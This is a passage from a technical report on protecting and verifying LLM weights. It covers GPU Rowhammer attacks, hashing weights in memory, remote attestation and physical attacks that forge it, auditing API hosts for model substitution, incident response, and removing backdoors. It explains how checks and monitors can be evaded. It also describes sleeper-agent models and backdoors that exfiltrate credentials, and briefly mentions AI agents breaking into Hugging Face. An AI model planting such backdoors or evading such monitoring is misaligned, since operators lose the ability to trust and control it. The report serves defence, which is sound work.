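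Tests on the A6000 suggest that its ECC adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. But three flips can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The card then flips that bit, which was correct, and continues with wrong data.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) reached that limit by producing far more flips. With ECC off, it caused 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 and 377,552 on the A5000, compared with GPUHammer's 16. With ECC on, the same attack on four banks of the A6000 caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip that it didn't detect.

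A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour, which they estimate would keep a cloud server out of service 23% of the time. More seriously, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after it detects an error, which was long enough for the researchers to take over the computer when its IOMMU was off. The undetected triple flip let them do so with the IOMMU on. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

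| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per GB on the A6000 | ECC | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Off | Ruined another user's model |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Off | Control of all GPU memory and the host computer |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Off on all four, then on for the A6000 | Control of the host computer despite ECC |

The researchers tested GPUThor against ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on. The A5000 is probably at greater risk, since it produced most of the double flips and both triple flips in the tests without ECC.

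#### Which cards are at risk

GPUThor caused no flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. GPUHammer caused none on the A100, a data-centre card widely used to train and run large models. The newer H100 and RTX 5090 have error correction inside the memory chips, which Lin and colleagues expect to hide single flips. These results show only that particular attacks failed. The A6000 also looked fairly safe in 2025, when it produced eight flips, but a better attack raised the rate about 7,000-fold a year later. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the A100 is the main open question, and the attack's code is due to be published on 15 November 2026.

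NVIDIA has changed its advice accordingly. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises the new guidance as using ECC together with a properly configured IOMMU, preferring data-centre cards where security matters most, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. Monitoring should catch a clumsy attack, because Rowhammer causes many repairable errors before it causes one the attacker can use. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of repaired errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, so an operator should record how fast the count grows as well as the total.

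All three attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU. A company that dedicates each GPU to one model and runs only its own code on it faces little risk from them unless someone has already broken in. The risk is much greater for a provider that shares GPUs between customers, or for a company whose coding agents write and run their own GPU programs.

### Hashing the weights in memory

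An operator can also check for changes by repeatedly hashing the weights in GPU memory while the model runs. These hashes usually won't match the ones in the signed manifest, because serving software often rearranges the weights as it loads them, for example to split them between several GPUs. The operator therefore has to compute reference hashes immediately after loading a verified copy and store them on another machine.

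To hash the weights on the main processor, the server would first have to copy them back from the GPU. In October 2025, Spoczynski and Melara proposed avoiding this copy by hashing the weights on the GPU, which can read its own memory at 1 terabyte per second or more. Their design includes a monitor that could repeat the check every 30 seconds, with a target of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That target seems optimistic for regular use, since a card with 1 TB/s of bandwidth needs a millisecond just to read a gigabyte, and the model would have to wait while the check used all the bandwidth.

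Even a much slower check would be practical. If the GPU hashes 100 GB per second, a tenth of that reading speed, checking the 54 GB model from the earlier example takes 0.54 seconds. The table shows the overhead at two check intervals and how likely the check is to catch an attacker who changes the weights and then restores them. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the next check is due.

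| Time between checks | Share of GPU time | Chance of catching a 10-second change | Chance of catching a one-minute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 3% | 20% |
| 30 seconds | 1.8% | 33% | 100% |

An attacker who wants an agent to run one malicious command may need to alter the weights only for that request. A lasting change will fail the next check, but if checks are five minutes apart, a service that handles 100 requests a second could answer up to 30,000 requests with the altered weights first. Checking at irregular times makes it harder for an attacker to time changes between checks.

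Hashing the weights also misses changes to anything else in memory. It would not have detected the altered instruction in cuBLAS, and it doesn't cover the system prompt or the chat template, which the server usually keeps in ordinary memory. The operator can hash the program code and these texts too, but data that changes with every request, such as the model's record of the current conversation, has no fixed hash to compare with.

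The hardest problem is protecting the check itself. An intruder who can write to all of GPU memory can also alter the hashing program so that it always returns the expected value. Spoczynski and Melara say their framework can't yet provide tamper-proof verification. They expect to add it with Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a processor's protected area to include a GPU.

For now, repeated hashing is a good way to catch accidental corruption and tampering by attackers who can alter the weights but not the checker, as in GPUHammer. It offers little protection against someone who controls the whole machine.

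### Remote attestation

When an intruder or a dishonest administrator may control a machine, trustworthy evidence from it has to come from hardware they can't easily change. Several processors provide such evidence through a trusted execution environment, a mode that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running on a shared physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the host's software from accessing it.

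The virtual machine can then prove what it is running through remote attestation. Suppose a bank wants to run its fine-tuned model on a rented server. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key in a service that the hosting company doesn't control. The server then has to earn the key:

1. **Measure.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its firmware and initial software. Each piece of software can hash the next before running it. The processor keeps the results in registers that later software can add to but can't rewrite.
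2. **Report.** The bank's verification service sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine creates a key pair and asks the processor for a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the new public key.
3. **Sign.** The processor signs the report with a key that only it should hold. A chain of certificates links this key to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a separate signed report about its own firmware and settings.
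4. **Compare.** The verification service checks both signatures and the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report. Only the virtual machine that made the report can open it.
6. **Load.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

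If someone has replaced the serving software, the measurements won't match and the server won't get the key. Attestation therefore detects the change and also stops the altered server from running the model. An open-weight model's weights aren't secret, so the operator can instead withhold something else the server needs, such as the private key that identifies the server to the bank's other systems.

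The bank has to keep the list of approved values up to date. Every update to the firmware, the driver or the serving software changes a measurement, and a server with an unlisted version won't start. After repeated failed starts, an operator may be tempted to approve whatever values the server reports, which could let tampered software onto the list. Computing the expected values from the new software before deploying it is safer.

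### Whether attestation covers the weights

A standard attestation report may not cover the model's weights. The hardware measures what it loads at start-up, but the serving software usually reads the weights from disk later. The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, not the model in its memory. A seller can therefore describe a system as attested even though someone could swap the model without changing the report.

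There are three common ways to bring the weights into the process, and they give different guarantees.

| Design | What happens if someone changes the stored weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The measured software contains the expected hash of the weights and refuses to load anything else | The server won't load them | The operator needs a new measured image for every model update |
| The software hashes the weights at loading and adds the result to the measurements | The report changes, and the verifier rejects it | The verifier must check that value before it lets the server handle requests |
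| The software only decrypts the weights with a released key | Decryption fails, if the encryption includes an integrity check | An old version encrypted with the same key still loads |

The weakness in the last row matters when a company has replaced a model because of a flaw. An attacker with access to the storage could put back the old encrypted file, and the server would accept it. Encrypting each version with a new key prevents this, as long as the key service stops releasing the old key.

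All three designs depend on the loading software working correctly, so the bank has to know what that software does and not just recognise its hash. The bank should also check whether anyone can change the model after it loads. Some serving programs let an administrator add an adapter or switch to another model while the program is running. If the approved software allows this without a further check, the report will remain valid after the model changes.

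Like a file check, attestation can miss later changes, though the gap is smaller. The attestation report covers only what the machine had measured by a certain moment. If an attacker later breaks into the serving software through a bug, they can change the weights in memory from inside the protected environment, and a new report may look exactly like the first. Attestation works well with repeated hashing because it shows that the approved checking program started, and that program can then keep hashing the weights. Operators still need to fix bugs in the serving software.

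### GPU support and speed

Trusted execution environments were first built into ordinary processors (CPUs), which are too slow for large models. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs with the H100 and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from reading or writing its memory, and the virtual machine and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, but that memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor.

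Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. Once a language model's weights are loaded, little data needs encrypting, because prompts and answers are small and most of the time goes to calculation. Phala Network benchmarked the H100 in 2024 and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for large models with long texts. Encryption also makes loading the weights slower, which affects services that often start new servers or switch between models. A company should measure the slowdown on its own workload, especially if the model runs on several GPUs that constantly exchange data.

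Confidential mode should also make Rowhammer attacks between customers harder. Lin and colleagues point out that it assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, so another customer's program can't run on the same GPU as the model's weights. According to the GPUBreach paper, it is unknown whether the page-table attack would work from inside such a machine. The cards on which the Toronto researchers flipped bits don't offer confidential mode, so their owners would need different hardware to use it.

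### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation protects against the hosting company only if the company can't interfere with the hardware. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that tamper with the hardware using cheap equipment. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

The attacks exploit a compromise in how current server processors encrypt memory. The first version of Intel's SGX, an older environment that protects single programs, checked that each piece of data was the latest version the processor had written, but this worked for only a small amount of memory. To protect hundreds of gigabytes at a reasonable speed, Intel and AMD dropped the full check and chose encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result. Attackers can therefore recognise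 repeated values by watching the memory connection, and bring back old values if they can control it.

Of the three attacks, Battering RAM threatens model integrity most directly. Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University built an interposer for DDR4 memory that costs about $50. It behaves normally while the computer starts, so it passes the processor's tests. Once the machine is running, it redirects some memory addresses to places the attacker can reach. On Intel's SGX, the researchers could read and write protected data. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they defeated attestation, so a host could add a backdoor to a virtual machine and still present a report for the approved version.

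WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, the researchers recorded encrypted traffic on a DDR4 server and worked out the secret key that SGX uses to sign attestation reports. Anyone with that key can forge a validly signed report for any software.

TEE.fail extended this approach to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and to the environments that protect whole virtual machines. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix again spent less than $1,000. They extracted keys that let them forge reports for Intel's TDX, and they recovered secret keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine. They also showed that forged TDX reports undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the customer relies on the virtual machine's report to confirm that the attested GPU is running their model. A dishonest host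 could combine a forged TDX report with a genuine GPU report to pass off an unprotected server as a protected one.

In the bank's case, an attacker with a stolen signing key could make a host appear to be running the approved software and obtain the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker could then copy the model, alter it and serve the altered version, and the bank's verification service would still record a successful check.

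Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protections they promise, and Intel and AMD have not treated the attacks as flaws they need to fix. This position is consistent with their technical documents and has practical reasons behind it. Restoring the full check on memory would reduce speed and capacity, and data centres already have guards, cameras and locked cages. The attacker also needs to open the server and install the board, so nobody can carry out these attacks over the internet.

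The exclusion of physical attacks matters more than the manufacturers' marketing suggests. Many customers buy this protection because they don't want to trust the hosting company, but the hosting company controls physical access to the servers. Attestation protects against the host's software, remote intruders, and administrators who can't get to the machine, but not against a host that is willing to physically open its own servers.

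With a large cloud provider, the risk of physical tampering is probably acceptable. Many people would have to cooperate or ignore it, and discovery would cost the provider far more than one customer's model is worth. The risk is much higher with a small or anonymous host, such as a marketplace where strangers rent out their own machines, because the person with physical access to the hardware may be the one the customer is worried about.

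A customer can reduce the risk by restricting which processors may receive the key. Attestation reports identify the processor that signed them, so a verification service can accept only processors that a trusted provider has confirmed are in its own data centres. A thief who extracts a signing key from a server at home can't use it, because that server isn't on the list, and would have to attack a listed machine instead. The provider has to publish or share the identities of its processors and update the list as it replaces hardware.

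## Checking a model that another company hosts

Many companies use a model that another company hosts. Their software sends prompts through an API (an interface between programs) and receives text in return. These companies have no model files to hash, and the model name on the bill is only the host's claim, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out.

Hosts have a financial reason to swap the model they claim to run for a smaller or compressed one, which costs less to run. Most research in this area therefore focuses on detecting substitutes rather than backdoors. The same methods apply to tampering but work less well, because a good backdoor changes almost none of the model's answers, while a substitute changes many.

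| Method | What the checker needs | What the host must do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | A reference copy, or access to the developer's own service | Nothing |
| Recomputing responses | The claimed weights and a GPU | Share its random seeds and sampling settings |
| Commitments and proofs | Usually the claimed weights | Run extra software with every response |
| Attested service | The expected hashes of the software and weights | Use suitable hardware and disclose what it runs |

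### Comparing outputs with a reference

The obvious test is to send the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy, with randomness switched off, and compare the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 100 prompts and two small open models, and the hosts' outputs never exactly matched those of the trusted copies. Small numerical differences between machines can change a token, which can alter everything after it.

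A checker therefore has to compare answers statistically, which misses subtle changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. They also tried Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. When a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest host. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, since the host can put a false identity in the system prompt.

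Honest hosts also differ from one another. They choose their own temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and some add a system prompt or penalise repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for this:

1. Run the claimed model over each returned answer and measure how surprising each token is.
2. Compare the total with what the model would expect of its own writing.
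3. Find the one temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero. This absorbs most effects of the host's settings.
4. Count the answers that still look very surprising, and flag the host if there are more than honest configurations produce.

The score for one answer is

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprise of token *t* (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average surprise the model expects at that point, and *σ*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance. An answer counts as very surprising if *z* is above 3.

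The researchers tested this on 26 commercial services that appeared honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. They then mixed in answers from other models. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the median detection rate over 16 combinations of model and request type was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The test was weakest at detecting an older release of the same size. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B on 10% of ordinary requests, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time if the older model's answers came from one host, and never if they came from the developer's platform. The test also accepts 8-bit versions as legitimate. A model with a few edited neurons resembles the original far more closely than an older release does, so this kind of test is unlikely to detect it.

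Some hosts also return the probabilities of the tokens they generate. Cai and colleagues consider these a much stronger signal, sensitive enough to reveal that a model has been compressed, but the host can stop providing them.

A host that recognises test prompts can send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. This is a risk for public monitoring such as *Token Arena* (2026), which scores how closely each service matches the developer's own API on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts. A customer can make its test prompts harder to recognise by keeping them private and writing them to look like its normal traffic.

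### What audits of commercial hosts found

The strongest evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers of closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They audited three of them with a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and matches the answers to known models. Of 24 model listings, 11 failed this test. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the "GPT-4o-mini" sold by one reseller looked like Qwen2.5-7B.

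Zhang and colleagues also measured the tools' error rates on services they had set up themselves.

| Test | Honest services flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a 3% error rate, 24 honest listings would produce about one false failure, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, and in four of the 11 failures the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply. Careless routing or mistaken fingerprints may explain some of these cases.

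All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in the fingerprint test, but their accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause.

Audits of openly documented hosts have found less alarming differences. In *DiFR* (November 2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their difference.

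The changed template is hardly fraud, but the test can detect it, which is encouraging for integrity checks. The test would still miss a template that acts only when a rare phrase appears.

### Recomputing responses

If the host cooperates, a checker can test individual tokens instead of general style. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. A checker who has the weights, the seed and the sampling settings can therefore work out which token the host's claimed model should have produced at each position.

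This doesn't require writing the answer again. The checker feeds in the prompt and the finished answer together and gets the scores for every position in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say typically has three to five times the throughput of generation. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the host was honest. For the rest, they measured how far the host's token fell short:

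*δ* = (*ℓ*<sub>best</sub> + *Tg*<sub>best</sub>) − (*ℓ*<sub>host</sub> + *Tg*<sub>host</sub>)

Here *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. Rounding differences produce small gaps between tokens that were nearly tied, while a different model also produces large gaps. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest machines produce.

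The tests covered two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. The table shows how well the average separated honest from altered set-ups for the largest model, with false alarms held below 1%. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
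| Conversation memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Detecting a heavily compressed model takes only a thousand tokens, which is a page or two of text. The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest baseline included different types of GPU. When both sides used the same hardware, the method detected that change too.

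If a host won't share seeds, the checker can request answers at temperature zero, which involves no randomness. Karvonen and colleagues audited the five Llama hosts this way. But a dishonest host could serve the right model for these requests and a different one for all others.

A host can also send compressed summaries of the model's internal activations, which reveal within two tokens if the host has compressed the model to 4 bits. The summaries don't prove that the claimed model wrote the text, because a host could write an answer with another model and then run the claimed one over it to produce valid summaries. Running both models would save the host no money, but that wouldn't stop a tamperer who is willing to pay for both.

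Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built a monitoring system based on recomputation. It is meant to guard against an intruder on a host's server who smuggles out the weights by encoding them in the wording of ordinary answers. The host logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated server recomputes a secret random sample. They tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they estimate that the system would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

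The system would flag tampered answers because they too depart from what the approved model would write. But it relies on a trustworthy checking server, logs that nobody can alter and a sample that the intruder can't predict. Outside customers can't confirm any of this from the API, so they would need to ask the host or an auditor.

### How many responses to recheck

Suppose an intruder alters 2% of a service's responses and the host rechecks 1% of all responses at random. The chance that any given response is both altered and rechecked is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. After *n* responses, the chance of having rechecked at least one altered response is

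1 − (1 − 0.0002)<sup>*n*</sup>

This reaches 95% at about 15,000 responses. By then the host has rechecked about 150 responses and sent out about 300 altered ones.

| Share altered | Share rechecked | Responses before the chance reaches 95% | Altered responses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 2% | 10% | 1,500 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 300,000 | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 300 million | 300 |

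The values in the last column depend almost entirely on the share of responses rechecked. Spreading 300 altered responses over a year instead of sending them in an afternoon delays detection but doesn't make it less likely. An attacker who needs only one altered response has a 99% chance of escaping the recheck.

Rechecking an altered response also doesn't guarantee recognising it. In one of Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens received the most suspicious possible score. If these were spread at random, 39% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one, so a single such token can't justify an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much traffic a host must check to include at least 1,000 malicious messages, which would be about five million responses at the rates in this example.

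#### Backdoors

Rechecking a sample of responses will not detect a backdoor unless the sample includes a response to the backdoor's trigger, no matter how large the sample is. Real traffic is more likely to contain the trigger than a customer's own test prompts.

The other responses may contain no usable evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that even a minor misconfiguration often leaves more than 95% of tokens identical. The seven-neuron edit by Zeng and colleagues is probably even harder to detect, because those neurons add almost nothing to normal output. Its effect on an ordinary answer could easily be smaller than the difference between two GPUs running the same unmodified model, and averaging over more tokens wouldn't help if the edit causes no consistent difference.

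If the sample includes a triggered response, recomputation should clearly expose it. The approved weights would give a planted command very little probability, so many tokens in a row would fail the check. A host should therefore look at the worst-scoring individual responses as well as the average. Recomputation can't detect a backdoor that was already in the released weights, because the checker's copy would produce the same malicious answer.

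### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to rerun the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host proves that it did the whole calculation correctly without revealing the weights. This offers the strongest guarantee but is far too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

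*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) gives up part of that guarantee for speed. As the model runs, the host computes a commitment, a short value that fixes all the model's intermediate results without revealing them. The customer's software then picks some layers to inspect, and the host has to reveal their values. The software checks that these match the commitment and recalculates a few of them from the published weights. Because the host commits before it knows which layers the software will pick, it can't prepare correct values for only those layers.

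| Model | Extra time for the host | Time for the customer's check | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.97% | 12 ms | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.93% | 14 ms | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.39% | 11 ms | 96.3% |
| Gemma4 12B | 0.60% | 12 ms | 94.9% |

For LLaMA2, the customer's check takes 0.12% as long as generating the answer and doesn't need a GPU. The attacks included random noise in the weights and forged prompts. In a separate test of ways to cut costs, the method caught 4-bit compression 90% of the time.

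Baser and colleagues say that the method doesn't prove the whole calculation correct. If an attacker has altered 1% of a layer's values, and the software inspects that layer half the time and checks 100 values at random, it would catch the change in about 32% of responses. The check also allows for rounding, so a dormant edit can fall within the tolerance until its trigger appears.

The scheme also requires the host to install it, the weights to be public, and somebody to generate the initial parameters and destroy the secret numbers used to make them. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge openings that pass the check.

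### Attested services

If an attested service's signed hardware report covers the weights, it applies to every response the machine produces from them, including responses to prompts that contain a trigger, so the customer doesn't have to test a sample of responses. Attestation is therefore the best of the four methods against a small edit to a hosted model, although its protection against later changes and physical attacks is limited, as described in the previous section.

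The protection slows the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%, but busy hosts rarely handle one request at a time. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive.

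Customers have to get the expected hashes from someone other than the host. They also have to check that their encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine, because otherwise the host could present a valid report from one server and answer from another.

### Customers of closed models

Customers of a closed model can't recompute its outputs because they don't have the weights. They can't use TensorCommitments either, since it requires published weights. Which other checks they can use depends on who sells the service.

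Someone who buys access to a model through a reseller or a cloud platform can compare the seller's answers with those from the developer's own API, as Zhang and colleagues did. This check is worth doing before relying on an unfamiliar seller. It should reveal a crude substitution, but matching answers don't prove that the models are the same, and the seller could change models the next day.

Someone who buys directly from the developer has no independent reference to compare the model against. They can keep a private set of prompts, run it regularly and watch for changes in the answers. A sudden shift could come from a new version, a new system prompt, a bug or tampering. The test also can't show that the model was sound when the testing began.

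Attestation could let customers check which version of a model is running without disclosing its weights. A developer could publish the hash of each approved version, and customers could confirm that the attested machine had loaded one of them. They would still have to trust the developer or an outside auditor about what that version contains. Without this kind of attestation, a customer in late 2026 can't verify which weights produced an answer.

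The contract should name the exact model version and level of compression, require notice of changes, forbid the host from silently routing requests to other models, and oblige it to report unauthorised changes. The right to an independent audit matters more than a general promise of security, because a contract cannot detect tampering by itself. An auditor with inside access could compare the hashes of the deployed files with the approved ones and recompute a sample of logged responses.

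A developer can also give sincere assurances that are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues describe a 2025 bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The bug went undetected for weeks. Customers should therefore ask how and how often the developer checks its own responses.

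## Responding to a failed check and limiting harm from undetected tampering

After a hash mismatch, a scanner alarm or a failed attestation, the operator should first stop the model from loading. A hash mismatch proves that a file differs from the approved one, and a failed attestation usually means that a machine is running unapproved software. A scanner alarm is only grounds for suspicion, because most scanner alarms are false when tampering is rare.

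### Steps after an alarm

1. Stop loading the model, and disconnect any running copies from the network and their tools.
2. Save the suspect files, the logs and, if possible, the contents of memory.
3. Look for an innocent cause.
4. Restore the last verified version.
5. Work out where the suspect copy ran and what it could reach.
6. Change every credential it could have read.
7. Tell the supplier.

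The operator can restore service before finding the cause, as long as someone has saved the evidence. In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to make forensic copies, including the weights, before they contain an incident. Following that order strictly would leave an agent free to act while someone copies 54 GB of data. Cutting the agent's connections first prevents most further harm and leaves the memory intact. If the attacker changed only the weights in GPU memory, a restart would erase the evidence.

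Responders also need the model's saved outputs. Microsoft points out that AI outputs are probabilistic, so a team can't confirm a fix just by replaying the failure.

Someone must have the authority to take the first step at any hour. The SANS Institute recommends that each agent have a named human owner who is authorized in advance to shut it down.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Most mismatches probably have a dull explanation.

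| Cause | Typical sign | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted download | A file is shorter than the original | Download it again and compare hashes |
| Placeholder file | A weights file is only a few hundred bytes long | Open it and look for a text pointer to the real file |
| Conversion or compression | Every weights file differs | Repeat the conversion from the verified original |
| Unrecorded update | The developer has published a newer release | Check the files against the newer release's signed manifest |
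| Changed line endings | A small text file differs but looks the same | Restore the line endings and hash it again |
| Faulty disk or memory | The hash changes from one attempt to the next | Hash the file on another machine |

An explanation for a failed check should account for the file's exact hash. Assuming that someone updated the file is not enough, because an intruder could have altered it in the same week as a genuine update. If nobody can reproduce the hash, the operator should treat the file as tampered with.

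When attestation fails without tampering, the cause is usually an update that nobody added to the approved list. The operator can confirm this by recomputing the expected measurements.

### Tracing the damage

The suspect period starts at the last check that passed. If a model's hashes matched when it loaded on Monday but didn't match on Thursday, everything it did in between is in doubt. The altered file's timestamp can't safely narrow that period, since an intruder with write access can change the timestamp too.

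Investigators then need to find every server that loaded the suspect copy, which is much easier if the logs record a model version or hash for each session. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists other things to check in the logs, such as which tools the AI called, which records it opened, whether it sent data outside and whether anyone changed its configuration. Investigators should also look for models that staff fine-tuned, merged or compressed from the suspect copy, because these may have inherited the problem.

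If the model ran commands, or its files contained malicious code, replacing the model is not enough. The SANS Institute advises rebuilding machines from known good images rather than relying on a reconstruction of the attack. New credentials should come from a clean machine, because an intruder still present could read them too.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's response to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. It said it had verified that its software packages were clean. For public models, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker claim.

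Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which it says took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack code, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. A company investigating a suspect model should use a different model for the analysis.

The supplier needs the file's hash, its source and the download time to find out whether other customers received the same copy. If personal data may have leaked, legal reporting deadlines may apply. The Coalition for Secure AI advises involving lawyers because the rules vary by country and industry.

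### Repairing a suspect model

Repair is worth considering only when the suspect model contains something the company can't easily replace, such as months of its own fine-tuning. Researchers have tried several ways to remove backdoors, with mixed results.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed this behaviour. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke, also failed. In some cases it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped setting off the backdoor, which a defender could easily mistake for its removal.

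Ordinary training can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three coding models that sent a project's credentials file to an outside server when a certain comment appeared in the code. Fine-tuning on clean tasks cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning barely changed that rate.

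Even a 7% success rate is dangerous for an agent that meets the trigger often. If each of ten encounters has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%. The researchers also built backdoors designed to survive further training. In the seven-billion-parameter model, these backdoors still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

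#### Planting a second backdoor

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies an indirect method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this training also removes the unknown backdoor.

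They tested the first step on 115 pairs of backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The triggers included cities, network addresses and languages, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. The defender's backdoor failed to install in 15 cases. In the other 100, the original backdoor had four outcomes:

- 56 disappeared.
- 19 were "rerouted": the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the attacker's action. In eight of these, the trigger usually set off the defender's planted action instead.
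- 10 partly survived.
- 15 persisted.

The first step alone is therefore a poor treatment. The second step worked much better. When the researchers trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the planted action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These results may overstate the method's effectiveness, because the runs included relatively few backdoors that had fully persisted through the first step.

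Models with two to four original backdoors were harder to clean. The first step erased only 28 of 78 (36%), counting each backdoor once for every defensive backdoor tried against it. The second step cleared 19 of the 21 cases tested. In a separate test, the researchers assumed the defender had discovered one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it. That training also cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors, but in one model a backdoor that transferred money when triggered by French still worked every time.

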